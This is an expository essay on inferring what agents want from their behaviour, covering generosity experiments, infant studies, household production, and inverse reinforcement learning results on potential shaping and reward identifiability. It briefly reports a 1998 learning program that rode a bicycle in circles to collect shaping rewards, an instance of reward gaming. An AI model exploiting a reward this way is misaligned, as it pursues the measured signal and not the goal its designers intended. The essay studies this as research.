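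Consistent giving shows that a student had a stable way of trading her own money against someone else's, but not why she gave. When a token was worth the same to giver and recipient, students gave away about 23 percent on average. Andreoni and Miller mention two other studies that used stricter "double blind" procedures to keep choices anonymous, and people in those gave 9 and 15 percent. The studies differ in other ways, but some people may give partly to look generous to the experimenter.

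Not everyone wanted more money. In one session, 34 students could reduce the value of all the tokens in a fixed division. When the division gave them only 20 or 10 tokens and the other student 110 or 130, several cut their own earnings to cut the other student's. An observer who assumed that people always take the larger payment would have misread these students' goals.

### Effort as a price

Effort, like spending, can show how much someone values a goal. If someone climbs a steep hill to reach one friend but turns back at the same hill when another friend is at the top, she seems to like the first friend more. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) found in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* that babies draw this kind of conclusion at ten months.

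Researchers showed 80 infants animations in which a character approached one of two others. It jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first, and jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. It reached each of them equally often, so an infant who only counted successes would have no reason to expect a preference. Then the character stood between the two on level ground and went to one of them. Infants looked for 27 seconds on average when it chose the first and 22 seconds when it chose the second. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so they seem to have expected the character to choose the one it had worked harder to reach.

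A taller barrier also means a longer and faster jump, and the infants might have been responding to that. Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments, whose infants are included in the 80, replacing the barriers first with ramps of varying steepness and then with gaps of varying width. The results were similar. They had predicted which choice infants would look at longer in these two experiments, but not in the first.

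Their model of the infants' reasoning is close to the one for willingness to pay. The character's utility is the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of the action:

U = R − C

If the three barriers require 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first goal must be worth between 1 and 2 units and the second between 2 and 3. The refusals matter as much as the jumps because they set the upper limits. The infants also avoided the problem with Vera and Leo, since both goals belonged to the same character. The experiments covered only physical effort, so they left open whether infants reason the same way about risk or mental effort.

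### Goods as ingredients

People often want goods as a means to something else, though so far we have treated the goods as what they want. A shopper who buys flour usually wants bread, and she may want the bread to give her friends supper. Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) proposed treating a household as a small factory that combines goods with its own time to make what it really wants. Seeing a play, for instance, takes an evening as well as a ticket. Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) argued similarly that people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. A meal can offer both nourishment and pleasure, and a dinner party offers company too.

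This approach can explain why people buy different things without assuming that their tastes differ. Suppose a takeaway dinner costs 20 dollars, while a home-cooked one takes 8 dollars of ingredients and an hour of work. For someone who could earn 10 dollars in that hour, the home-cooked dinner costs 18 dollars including lost earnings, so she cooks. For someone who could earn 30, it costs 38, so she orders the takeaway. Both may want a hot dinner equally, but an observer who looked only at their shopping might conclude that one likes cooking and the other doesn't.

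Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter (1975), in *The Relevance of the Household Production Function*, objected that tastes and household technology often can't be separated. Suppose Grace could earn 30 dollars an hour but cooks anyway. She may enjoy an hour of cooking enough to pay 20 dollars for it, which brings the cost of her dinner down to 18 dollars. Or she may get no pleasure from cooking but need only twenty minutes, which has the same effect on the cost. In the first case the hour produces enjoyment as well as dinner, so the cost of the dinner depends on her tastes. Her tastes also affect the cost per portion when a second portion costs less to make than the first, because that cost then depends on how much she wants to eat.

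An observer could time Grace to find out whether she is a fast cook, but cooking time is unusually easy to measure. When the supposed product is friendship or good health, nobody has a good measure of how much of it a household produces from what it buys, so almost any purchase can be explained by either tastes or technology.

### Paying less for means

All of this assumes that people will pay as much for a means as it contributes to the goal. If an evening out is worth 60 dollars to someone, it shouldn't matter to him how the 60 dollars is divided between dinner and parking. Fishbach suggests in *Get It Done* that it does matter. Many people who would order a 12-dollar cocktail will drive around the block several times rather than pay the same amount for valet parking.

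Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach (2018) studied this reluctance in *Eyes on the Prize*. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Want to Motivate People?* (2018), they asked some people to bid for a signed copy of a book and others to bid for a tote bag with the same signed book inside. The first group offered about 23 dollars on average and the second 12. Anyone who didn't want the bag could have thrown it away, so the bag and book together should have been worth at least as much as the book alone. Shaddy and Fishbach argue that the second group bid less because they disliked paying for the bag, which they saw as a means of getting the book.

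Another experiment presented a chef's knife as the goal and a cutting board as the means, or the other way round. People would pay almost 3 dollars more for whichever item was the goal. Similarly, people who read one article to understand a second spent more time on the second, but those asked to understand both divided their time equally.

Someone who wants dinner may still be reluctant to pay for parking, so an observer who judges how much he wants dinner by what he will pay to park may guess too low. His reluctance could also be a clue to which of the two he regards as the goal, but only if the observer already knows what he would normally pay for each. Even then, he may be refusing to pay because he expects to find a free space.

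## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Many different goals lead to exactly the same behaviour. Someone who watches a man drive past a paid parking space has seen only one of his choices. An observer who followed him for years, knew all his options, and could be sure that he never made a mistake would learn a great deal about him, but might still be unable to say whether he values money for itself.

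### Goals that fit any record

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first formal statement of it. In the simplest version, the observer knows the agent's policy, a rule for what she does in each state, and assumes that it is optimal, meaning that no other policy would bring her more total reward. The observer then looks for the reward functions that would make the policy optimal.

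A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. An agent with this reward function is indifferent between all outcomes, so every policy is optimal for her.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general answer for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

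(P_π − P_a) V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

Here V lists the value of each state if the agent follows the policy. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a contains the corresponding probabilities if the agent takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the policy leads to states at least as valuable on average as those a leads to. If R is zero in every state, so is V, and the condition holds for any policy. If two different reward functions satisfy the condition, so does any weighted average of them, which means that infinitely many reward functions do.

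Some of these explanations differ only in the units of reward, which are as arbitrary as those of utility. Adding the same amount to every utility never changes which behaviour is best, but adding the same amount to every reward can, if the agent can affect the number of steps. If she could stop early, an extra point for each step would give her a reason to carry on.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the explanations that remain, a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes a reward that is always zero, under which all policies are equally good. But it is only a rule of thumb, since people often choose between options they like almost equally.

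### Enjoying payday

Marta can take a one-day job and spend her wages on a holiday the next day. The holiday gives her a reward of 10, while the work and the wages themselves give her no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the job and then the holiday is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her.

Iris has the same options, but she enjoys getting her wages, which gives her a reward of 4.5. She likes the holiday as much as Marta does but loses 5 by parting with the money, so spending it gives her a net reward of 5. Her total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is also 9. She also loses 0.5 for each day she keeps the money unspent.

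An observer would see both women take the job and leave for their holiday the next day. They also agree about every other plan open to them:

| Plan | Marta's total | Iris's total |
|---|---|---|
| Turn down the job | 0 | 0 |
| Work, then take the holiday | 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Work, wait a day, then take the holiday | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.1 |
| Work, then lose the wages | 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
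| Work, then keep the wages for ever | 0 | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |

Iris dislikes holding on to her wages, which may seem odd for someone who loves money. One explanation is that she enjoys half of the holiday in advance, on payday. If she then puts the holiday off, she has already enjoyed part of it though it is no nearer, and the 0.5 makes up for this.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Iris is an example of a general result, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved for reinforcement learning. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add

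γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every step. The set of optimal policies stays the same. Φ is called a potential function, and the change is called potential shaping. For Iris, Φ is 5 when she has her wages and 0 otherwise. So she gets an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when the wages arrive, 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for each day she keeps them, and −5 when they go.

To see why this works, follow an agent through any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

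[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), which the second subtracts. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If there are finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so the first term goes to zero as T grows and the total approaches −Φ(s₀).

This total depends only on where the agent starts, so every path from there gains or loses the same amount. The same is true of averages over paths when chance plays a part, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them, because subtracting them is itself potential shaping, with −Φ in place of Φ.

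If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, so the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* subtract Φ at the final state as well. If Marta and Iris both knew they would die the night after payday, Marta would have no reason to take the job, but Iris would take it for the 4.5 unless she also lost 5 for dying with the money unspent.

Since Φ can be any function, the same behaviour can also fit stranger rewards than Iris's. Let Φ be the value of each state to Marta, which is 9 before the job and 10 once she has her wages. The reward for doing the job now is then 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and the reward for the holiday is 10 − 10 = 0. Putting the job off for a day gives 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and putting the holiday off gives −1. Someone with these rewards enjoys neither money nor holidays and only dislikes delay, yet she does exactly what Marta does. Klassen (2016), in slides on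 the 1999 paper, notes that a potential of this kind would make learning easy. The learner could find the best action from the immediate reward alone.

Extra rewards that don't cancel out can change behaviour a great deal. Klassen gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 for each step and gains 100 on reaching a goal. To help her learn, we add 3 for every step in the right direction. She now gains 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so each round trip gains her 1. Without discounting, she does best to repeat it forever. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm's learning program similarly rode a bicycle in circles around its starting point, because they had rewarded it for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. In Klassen's example, subtracting an extra 3 for each step back makes the round trip lose 2, as it did originally. Iris's loss on parting with her wages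 likewise stops her from gaining by collecting them, giving them back and collecting them again.

Watching Iris learn might not help the observer either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learning program that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't but starts with correspondingly higher estimates of what its actions are worth. For several standard learning methods, the two make the same updates, and under many rules for choosing actions their behavior is indistinguishable. So a novice who seems to enjoy earning money may only have started with high expectations of what it would bring.

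### A voucher that expires tonight

Suppose the employer now pays with a holiday voucher instead of cash, and the voucher expires on the night after payday. Dora gets a reward of 10 from the holiday, like Marta, but also gets 2 for every day she keeps a voucher. If she keeps this one, she gets 2 today and nothing afterwards, which is less than the 10 she gets from using it, so she goes on holiday, as Marta and Iris do.

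If the voucher never expires, keeping it is worth

2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

while using it is still worth 10, so Dora keeps it for good. Marta and Iris still use theirs at once. Even one extra day of validity would separate them. Dora could then keep the voucher today and use it tomorrow, for 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, whereas the same delay would reduce Marta's total from 10 to 9.

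An observer who mistakes Iris for Marta will predict Iris's choices correctly whether or not vouchers expire, but one who mistakes Dora for Marta will predict Dora's correctly only while vouchers expire. The second kind of ambiguity is harmful, because an assistant that booked holidays for Dora on this basis would soon use up vouchers she would rather have kept.

Dora's extra reward is harmful because it isn't potential shaping. To make it so, we would need 0.9Φ − Φ = 2 while she has the voucher, so Φ = −20. She would then have to lose 18 when she receives a voucher and gain an extra 20 when she uses it. Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping and multiplying rewards by a positive number are the only changes of this sort that are safe without further knowledge of the agent's surroundings. Any other change may alter which behaviour is optimal in some surroundings, as Dora's does when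 vouchers stop expiring.

### What mistakes reveal

If Dora always makes the best choice, her behavior with expiring vouchers doesn't reveal that she likes keeping them. She would still go on holiday if the reward for keeping them were 9 instead of 2. But people sometimes choose options they like less, and how often they do so may show how much less they like them.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which reward functions are consistent with an agent's behaviour under different models of how she chooses. If she always chooses optimally, one can assign almost any new value to each state and adjust the rewards to match, as long as the best actions remain best. The observer therefore learns which actions are best but usually not how the others rank. Even this assumes that when several actions are equally good,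 the agent sometimes takes each of them. If she always takes the same one out of habit, the observer can't tell which others are just as good.

A common model of noisy choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action a is proportional to

exp(β Q(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect if she takes the action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Using an expiring voucher is better than letting it lapse by 10 for Marta and by 8 for Dora. For Iris it brings 5, and letting it lapse brings −5, so the difference is again 10. If β is 0.5 for all three, Marta and Iris will each let about 7 vouchers in a thousand lapse and Dora about 18. A patient observer could thus tell Dora from the other two, but not Marta from Iris. A reward of zero is no longer a possible explanation either, since someone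 with no preferences would let half her vouchers lapse.

The observer may not know β. If it were 0.625 for Dora, she would let 7 in a thousand lapse, just like Marta. But she would also be more careful than Marta in other decisions. For both women, taking the job is worth 9 more than turning it down, so Marta would turn down about 11 jobs in a thousand and Dora only 4. Comparing mistakes across decisions can therefore reveal differences between agents that mistakes in one decision don't.

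A third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes the agent seeks reward while keeping her behaviour as random as she can. Such an agent favors plans that don't depend on getting every step right. For example, a traveler might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because she could miss a connection. Skalse and Abate prove that under this model, as under Boltzmann rationality, the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour differ only by potential shaping and by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. As long as the agent's surroundings and discount factor don't change, all these functions rank every policy in the same order, so the observer can safely use any of them to predict her behaviour or advise her.

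These results assume that the observer has the right model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning both the model and the goal from the same behaviour is even harder.

### When the surroundings or the discount factor change

Two agents can value an action's possible results differently and still behave the same way, if the action's expected reward is the same for both. Suppose the holiday is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, and Marta's 10 is an average of 15 for sun and 5 for rain. Her sister gets 5 for sun and 15 for rain. They will make the same choices, and the same mistakes at the same rates, as long as neither can affect or predict the weather. But if the travel company moves its holidays to a place where it is sunny 90 percent of the time, the holiday becomes worth 14 to Marta and 6 to her sister, who would then rather spend her wages on a concert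 worth 8.

A reward for something that never happens, however large the reward, has no effect on expected reward. Suppose what Dora really enjoys is waking up with a voucher that is still valid. As long as vouchers expire overnight, this never happens, so she lets no more of them lapse than Marta does. Even a perfect record of her choices and mistakes would then not show how she will behave when the employer introduces vouchers that last.

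Skalse and Abate show that under all three models, any difference between the old surroundings and the new, however small, can make the observer's conclusions useless. They measure how much two reward functions disagree about policies on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever the observer sees, some of the reward functions that fit it will disagree by 1, or by an amount arbitrarily close to 1, in the new surroundings. For example, if one sister got 1,010 for sun and −990 for rain, and the other the reverse, the holiday would be worth 10 to both with a 50 percent chance of sun. With a 51 percent chance, it would be worth 30 to one and −10 to the other.

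This result is a worst case because the proof allows every conceivable reward function, including ones that give the weather far more weight than most people would. An observer who can rule out such extreme reward functions should infer goals more accurately. An observer can also learn more by watching the same person in several different environments (Amin and Singh; Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

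Potential shaping is harmless when the surroundings change, but not when the discount factor does. Skalse and Abate also prove that even a small difference in the discount factor can make it harmful, except where actions have no effect on what happens next. Suppose Marta and Iris both become less patient, so that their discount factor falls to 0.5. Working and then going on holiday is now worth 5 to Marta, but 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 to Iris. If a friend offers each of them a day out worth 6 instead of the job, Marta will accept and Iris will go to work, whereas both would have gone to work before the change. An assistant that planned for Iris using its own discount factor could choose wrongly for her even if neither woman had changed.

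With a fixed discount factor, however, we could not tell the two women apart by any choice they made. Skalse and Abate consider an agent who ranks all lotteries over complete courses of events. Two reward functions give the same ranking of these lotteries exactly when they differ by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. So even if we applied the lottery method of measuring utility to whole lives, we would get the same answers for Marta and Iris.

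Whether Marta and Iris have different goals depends on what rewards represent. If rewards only rank the ways a life could go, the two want the same thing, and the 4.5 on payday is just a result of how we wrote that goal down. If rewards represent what someone enjoys at each moment, Iris enjoys getting paid and Marta doesn't. An observer would need other evidence to find this out, such as how each of them looks when the wages arrive.

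An observer might still prefer the simpler explanation, in which only the holiday brings any reward. Skalse and Abate note that if we allow only reward functions that reward a single kind of step, no two of them differ by potential shaping, which removes this source of ambiguity. But the restriction helps only if Iris's real goal is that simple. If she also enjoyed payday, the observer would still conclude that she cares only about the holiday.

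## How changed circumstances separate means from ends

Dora and Marta used their holiday vouchers in the same way until the vouchers stopped expiring, which revealed a difference between them that years of the old routine would not have shown. An observer who wants to know whether someone pursues money for its own sake can work out in advance which changes to look for.

### Four tests

Helen, who wants a house, and Ruth, who likes having money, save the same amount each month. The table shows how each should respond to four changes.

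| Change | Helen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link: the council starts giving out houses by waiting list, and nobody can buy one | Saves less | Saves as before |
| Spoil or satisfy the goal: she goes off the idea of owning a house, or inherits one | Saves less | Saves as before, and sells any house she inherits |
| Give the means away: a relative hands her the price of a house | Buys the house, then saves less | Banks the gift and saves as before |
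| Offer a better route: a charity will give her a house if she spends a year of weekends building it | Builds the house and saves less | Declines, unless she could sell the house |

The chocolate lover in Yudkowsky's example responds to two of these changes. Driving to the shop will no longer get them chocolate once they learn it has none, and the pizza service offers a better way to get it.

Helen probably won't stop saving altogether, because she has other uses for money. If her saving falls from a third of her salary to a tenth, the house was probably her main reason for saving but not the only one.

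A fall in saving is also stronger evidence of the saver's goal than no change is. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a saver wants a house or wants money for itself. After the council's announcement, a saver who wants a house cuts her saving with a probability of only 0.6, since she may not have heard the news or may have found another use for the money. A saver who wants money for itself cuts her saving with probability 0.05. If the saver cuts back, the probability that she wanted a house rises from 0.5 to about 0.92. If she keeps saving as before, the probability that she wants money for itself rises from 0.5 to only about 0.70.

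### Habit

People may also carry on out of habit. Psychologists who study animal learning meet this problem in outcome devaluation, a version of the second test. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some, and later returns the rat to the lever. No food arrives during this last stage, because otherwise the rat could learn on the spot that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and a fall in pressing wouldn't show what it had been pressing for.

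A rat that presses the lever less was presumably pressing for the food, at least in part. One that presses as much as before may like pressing levers, or it may have practised so much that it now presses whenever it sees one.

An observer can tell a habit from a final goal by interrupting the behaviour and seeing whether the agent tries to resume it. Suppose Helen inherits a house, and a standing order keeps moving a third of her salary into savings. If the bank cancels the order by mistake and she never sets it up again, she was probably not saving for the sake of having money.

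### Free money and swapped rewards

A lottery picks winners by chance, so winners and losers who bought the same number of tickets should be much alike apart from the prize money. Whether we can conclude that winners who keep their jobs like working depends on the size of the prize.

Suppose Bruno earns $30,000 a year from his job and collects another $10,000 in rent. His utility is the natural logarithm of his income in thousands of dollars, minus 0.5 if he works, because he dislikes his job.

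| Prize, thousands a year for life | Utility his wages add | Does he work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 40 − ln 10 ≈ 1.39 | Yes |
| 20 | ln 60 − ln 30 ≈ 0.69 | Yes |
| 40 | ln 80 − ln 50 ≈ 0.47 | No |

Bruno works only for the money, but he keeps working after winning the smaller prize. A colleague who enjoyed the job would also keep working, so an observer could tell them apart only if they won the larger prize.

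An observer can sometimes change the situation so that the agent has to give up either the means or the goal. Suppose a woman pulls a red cloth to bring a toy duck within reach, while a toy car sits on a blue cloth. If we swap the toys and she pulls the blue cloth, she wanted the duck. If she pulls the red one again, she may like the cloth, or may not have noticed the swap. Similarly, if two firms swapped their rates of pay, an observer could see whether Bruno chose the one that now paid more.

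### Choosing what to change

An observer with enough control over an agent's surroundings could, in principle, find out nearly everything about what the agent wants. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. Some of these paths pass through another square, y. The agent may get nothing from y, or it may like y but less than x.

Moving the walls can show whether the agent likes y. In one new layout, its route shows that it does. In another, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If its discount factor is 0.8 and it stays at the square it chooses, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about 21 percent.

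According to Amin and Singh, further experiments can remove this kind of ambiguity, but even unlimited experiments cannot determine the units of reward, whether the agent gets the same extra reward in every state, or whether it has any preferences at all.

They then imagine an observer who can make any action lead to any state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. The agent then chooses between staying in some other state forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, as in the lottery method of measuring utility. The observer can test all the states at once, so about 20 experiments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 1 percent.

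In such an experiment, an agent that has money would stay in that state forever, with nothing to buy. An agent that wants money only for what it buys would rank this state no higher than having none. The procedure works because it removes every consequence that could make money useful.

Nobody can do this to a person, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only choose from a limited set of environments. They simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even with the best single maze they tried, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5. They did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

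These results assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its rewards depend only on its current state, and that those rewards stay the same across environments. The observer also has to know the agent's discount factor and how each environment works.

### Two environments or two discount factors

An observer may need far fewer environments if the agent makes informative mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent who chooses noisily, as in the maximum causal entropy model. The observer knows β, her reliability in picking the better option, and sees the probability π(a|s) with which she takes each action a in each state s. Her reward for an action is then

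f(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(next state)]

where v is the value of each state to her and E is the average over the states that might come next. The observer doesn't know v, and any choice of v gives a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The observed probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for the value of each state.

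A second environment gives a second equation for the same rewards, with its own v. If the two environments differ enough, only one reward function satisfies both equations, up to adding a constant.

Suppose Petra takes the same one-day job as Marta. Marta works only for the holiday she can buy with her wages. Petra gets 4.5 from doing the job, whether or not it pays, loses 0.5 for each day she keeps her wages, and loses 5 when she spends them. She likes the holiday itself as much as Marta does. While the job pays, the two behave identically, even in their mistakes. If the employer stops paying, Marta has no reason to turn up, but Petra still gets 4.5 from the work.

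The new environment has to break the connection between the means and the end. Moving both women to a city where the same job brings the same wages wouldn't reveal which goal each one has. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains such failures in terms of potential shaping. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment has the same effect as shaping it another way in the second, no data from the two can show whether the reward has been shaped. Cao and colleagues add that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the agent's behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

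Their result also covers two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. As we saw, Marta and Iris, who enjoys payday, choose differently once their discount factor falls to 0.5. Skalse and Abate treat this sensitivity as a danger to an observer predicting behaviour, but it is useful to one trying to identify a goal. However, it is hard to know that two people have the same rewards before we know what either of them wants.

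A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If a festival's tokens become worthless on Sunday night, someone who wants them only to buy food will lose interest in them as the evening passes, while someone who likes collecting them won't. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and others, prove that an observer can identify someone's rewards up to a constant by watching her approach a known deadline. This requires that her rewards don't change over time, that the observer knows what she gets at the end, and that her possible choices lead through sufficiently varied sequences of states.

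### Rewards that depend only on the state

With stronger assumptions about the reward, a single environment may be enough. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) assume that the agent's reward depends only on its current state and require all states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

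To see why links matter, suppose every day at work leads to a payday, and nobody gets a payday any other way. One worker values the work at 0 and payday at 10, and another values the work at 9 and payday at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to work is worth 9 to both, so they always make the same choice. Now suppose workers can go home without collecting their wages, so a day at work no longer has to lead to a payday. The first worker will always collect, but the second has no reason to.

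The links aren't enough if the agent has no control over which state comes next. Suppose the employer fails to pay half the time. The work is then worth 4.5 to the first worker, the same as it would be to someone who got 4.5 from the work and nothing from payday. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues didn't state precisely what choices the agent must have. They prove that the result holds when each action has only one possible outcome, or when the agent has at least as many sufficiently different actions as possible next states.

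Fu and colleagues built a learning program on this idea. It estimates a reward for each state and a separate potential function that accounts for any shaping, then discards the potential function. In small random environments with 16 states, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant. Another version, in which rewards could also depend on actions, learned a shaped reward that led to behaviour only slightly better than chance after the environment changed.

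They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A program that copied the original movements scored −59. One that learned afresh from the state-only reward scored 130, by turning the ant round and crawling on its hind legs. With the true reward it would have scored 316, so the learned reward transferred only partly. Restricting the reward to states can also lower scores when nothing changes. On another simulated runner, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840, perhaps because the true reward for that task also depends on actions.

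### Why the four tests can't separate Marta and Iris

Petra enjoys doing the job, but Iris enjoys the arrival of her wages. Her reward belongs to a transition, the step from one state to the next, so she gets it only if that step actually happens. None of the four tests can separate her from Marta:

| Change | Total for Marta | Total for Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever spend the wages | 0 from working | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |
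| The holiday becomes worthless | 0 from working, then going | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
| Someone gives her the wages for nothing | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Someone gives her the holiday for nothing | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, Iris loses 0.5 for each day she keeps the money, and these losses add up to the 4.5 she gained on payday. Other changes to her surroundings do no better. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the extra rewards cancel out regardless of how one state leads to another.

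This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result about two environments because they assume that each action has the same reward in both. When the employer stops paying, Petra's reward for doing the job is still 4.5, but Iris's falls to zero because no wages arrive. Fu and colleagues make the stronger claim that any reward which leads to the right choices in every environment must depend only on the state. That seems correct if rewards can depend only on states and actions, but Iris is a counterexample if they can also depend on the resulting state.

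The two women could still behave differently if they chose in another way. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if adding the same amount to every option's value does not change the choice. Suppose both women accept the first option worth at least 8. Once they have their wages, the holiday is worth 10 to Marta but 5 to Iris, so Marta goes and Iris keeps looking.

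An observer may not need to separate final goals from instrumental ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general test, in which data are good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer for that purpose. By this standard, we know enough about Marta and Iris to book their holidays, but not to say which of them enjoys payday.

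### Changing the company

People often act for each other's sake, so a change in who they are with can be as informative as a change in their surroundings. Suppose Sana cooks for her housemate. The meal is worth 4 to the housemate, and cooking it is worth 2 to Sana overall. She may get 2 from cooking itself and not care about the housemate's pleasure, or she may get nothing from cooking itself and give that pleasure half the weight of her own. Then she moves in with someone who gets only 1 from the meal. Cooking is still worth 2 to her in the first case, but only 0.5 in the second. If she could watch a film worth 1 to her instead, her choice would show why she cooks.

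Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a similar result for people who interact over many steps. Each person's reward is her own enjoyment plus a weight (possibly negative) times the average enjoyment of the others in her group. An observer who sees only one group can determine each person's enjoyment only up to potential shaping, even if the observer knows all the weights. If everyone appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can determine each person's enjoyment up to a constant. Under these conditions, not knowing the weights adds no further ambiguity. In the best case, one extra person and three groups are enough.

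The proof assumes that people know each other's rewards, respond to each other optimally apart from some noise, and care equally about everyone they meet. The last assumption is doubtful when some of those people are family or friends. If Sana's first housemate was her sister and the second is a stranger, she may stop cooking because she cares less about the stranger, even if the stranger would enjoy the meal just as much.

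### Conditions that nobody has seen

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in new conditions, because its choices also depend on what it expects to happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can still predict. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions it has already met.

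In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments to get as many good outcomes as possible. Forty percent of its patients have healthy blood pressure. It will next treat people who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy blood pressure, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
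| Unhealthy blood pressure | 60% | 60% |
| Good outcomes the system may expect with the second drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The ranges are wide because nobody has seen how the patients in the third row would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were healthy. The system may expect all of them to do well, or none. It may therefore expect B to be up to 80 percentage points better than A or up to 40 worse, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

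If 90 percent of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, each range would be only 10 points wide, and the observer could often tell which treatment the system would choose. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a decision from the data. When it fails, they can construct two sets of beliefs that fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices.

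This gives someone inferring goals a reason to prefer changes of a kind the agent has met before. If Helen keeps saving after the council introduces its waiting list, it may be because she expects the scheme to collapse within a year. If she has seen the council keep such schemes going before, that explanation is less likely.

### Restraint

An observer may also be able to tell means from ends by what an agent takes care not to damage. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he doesn't care if the oven melts. But when he goes out to buy cocoa, he takes care not to break the eggs or spill the milk, because he still needs them for the cake. They argue that pursuing a means therefore involves restraint that pursuing a final goal doesn't.

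The restraint is stronger in their second example, a restaurant whose chefs all want it to succeed. A chef baking a cake doesn't know what the next customer will order, so he avoids using up ingredients that other dishes may need. He also puts the eggs back where the other chefs will find them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that AI systems could pursue all their goals this way and so avoid interfering with people, but they support this with thought experiments and a research plan rather than results.

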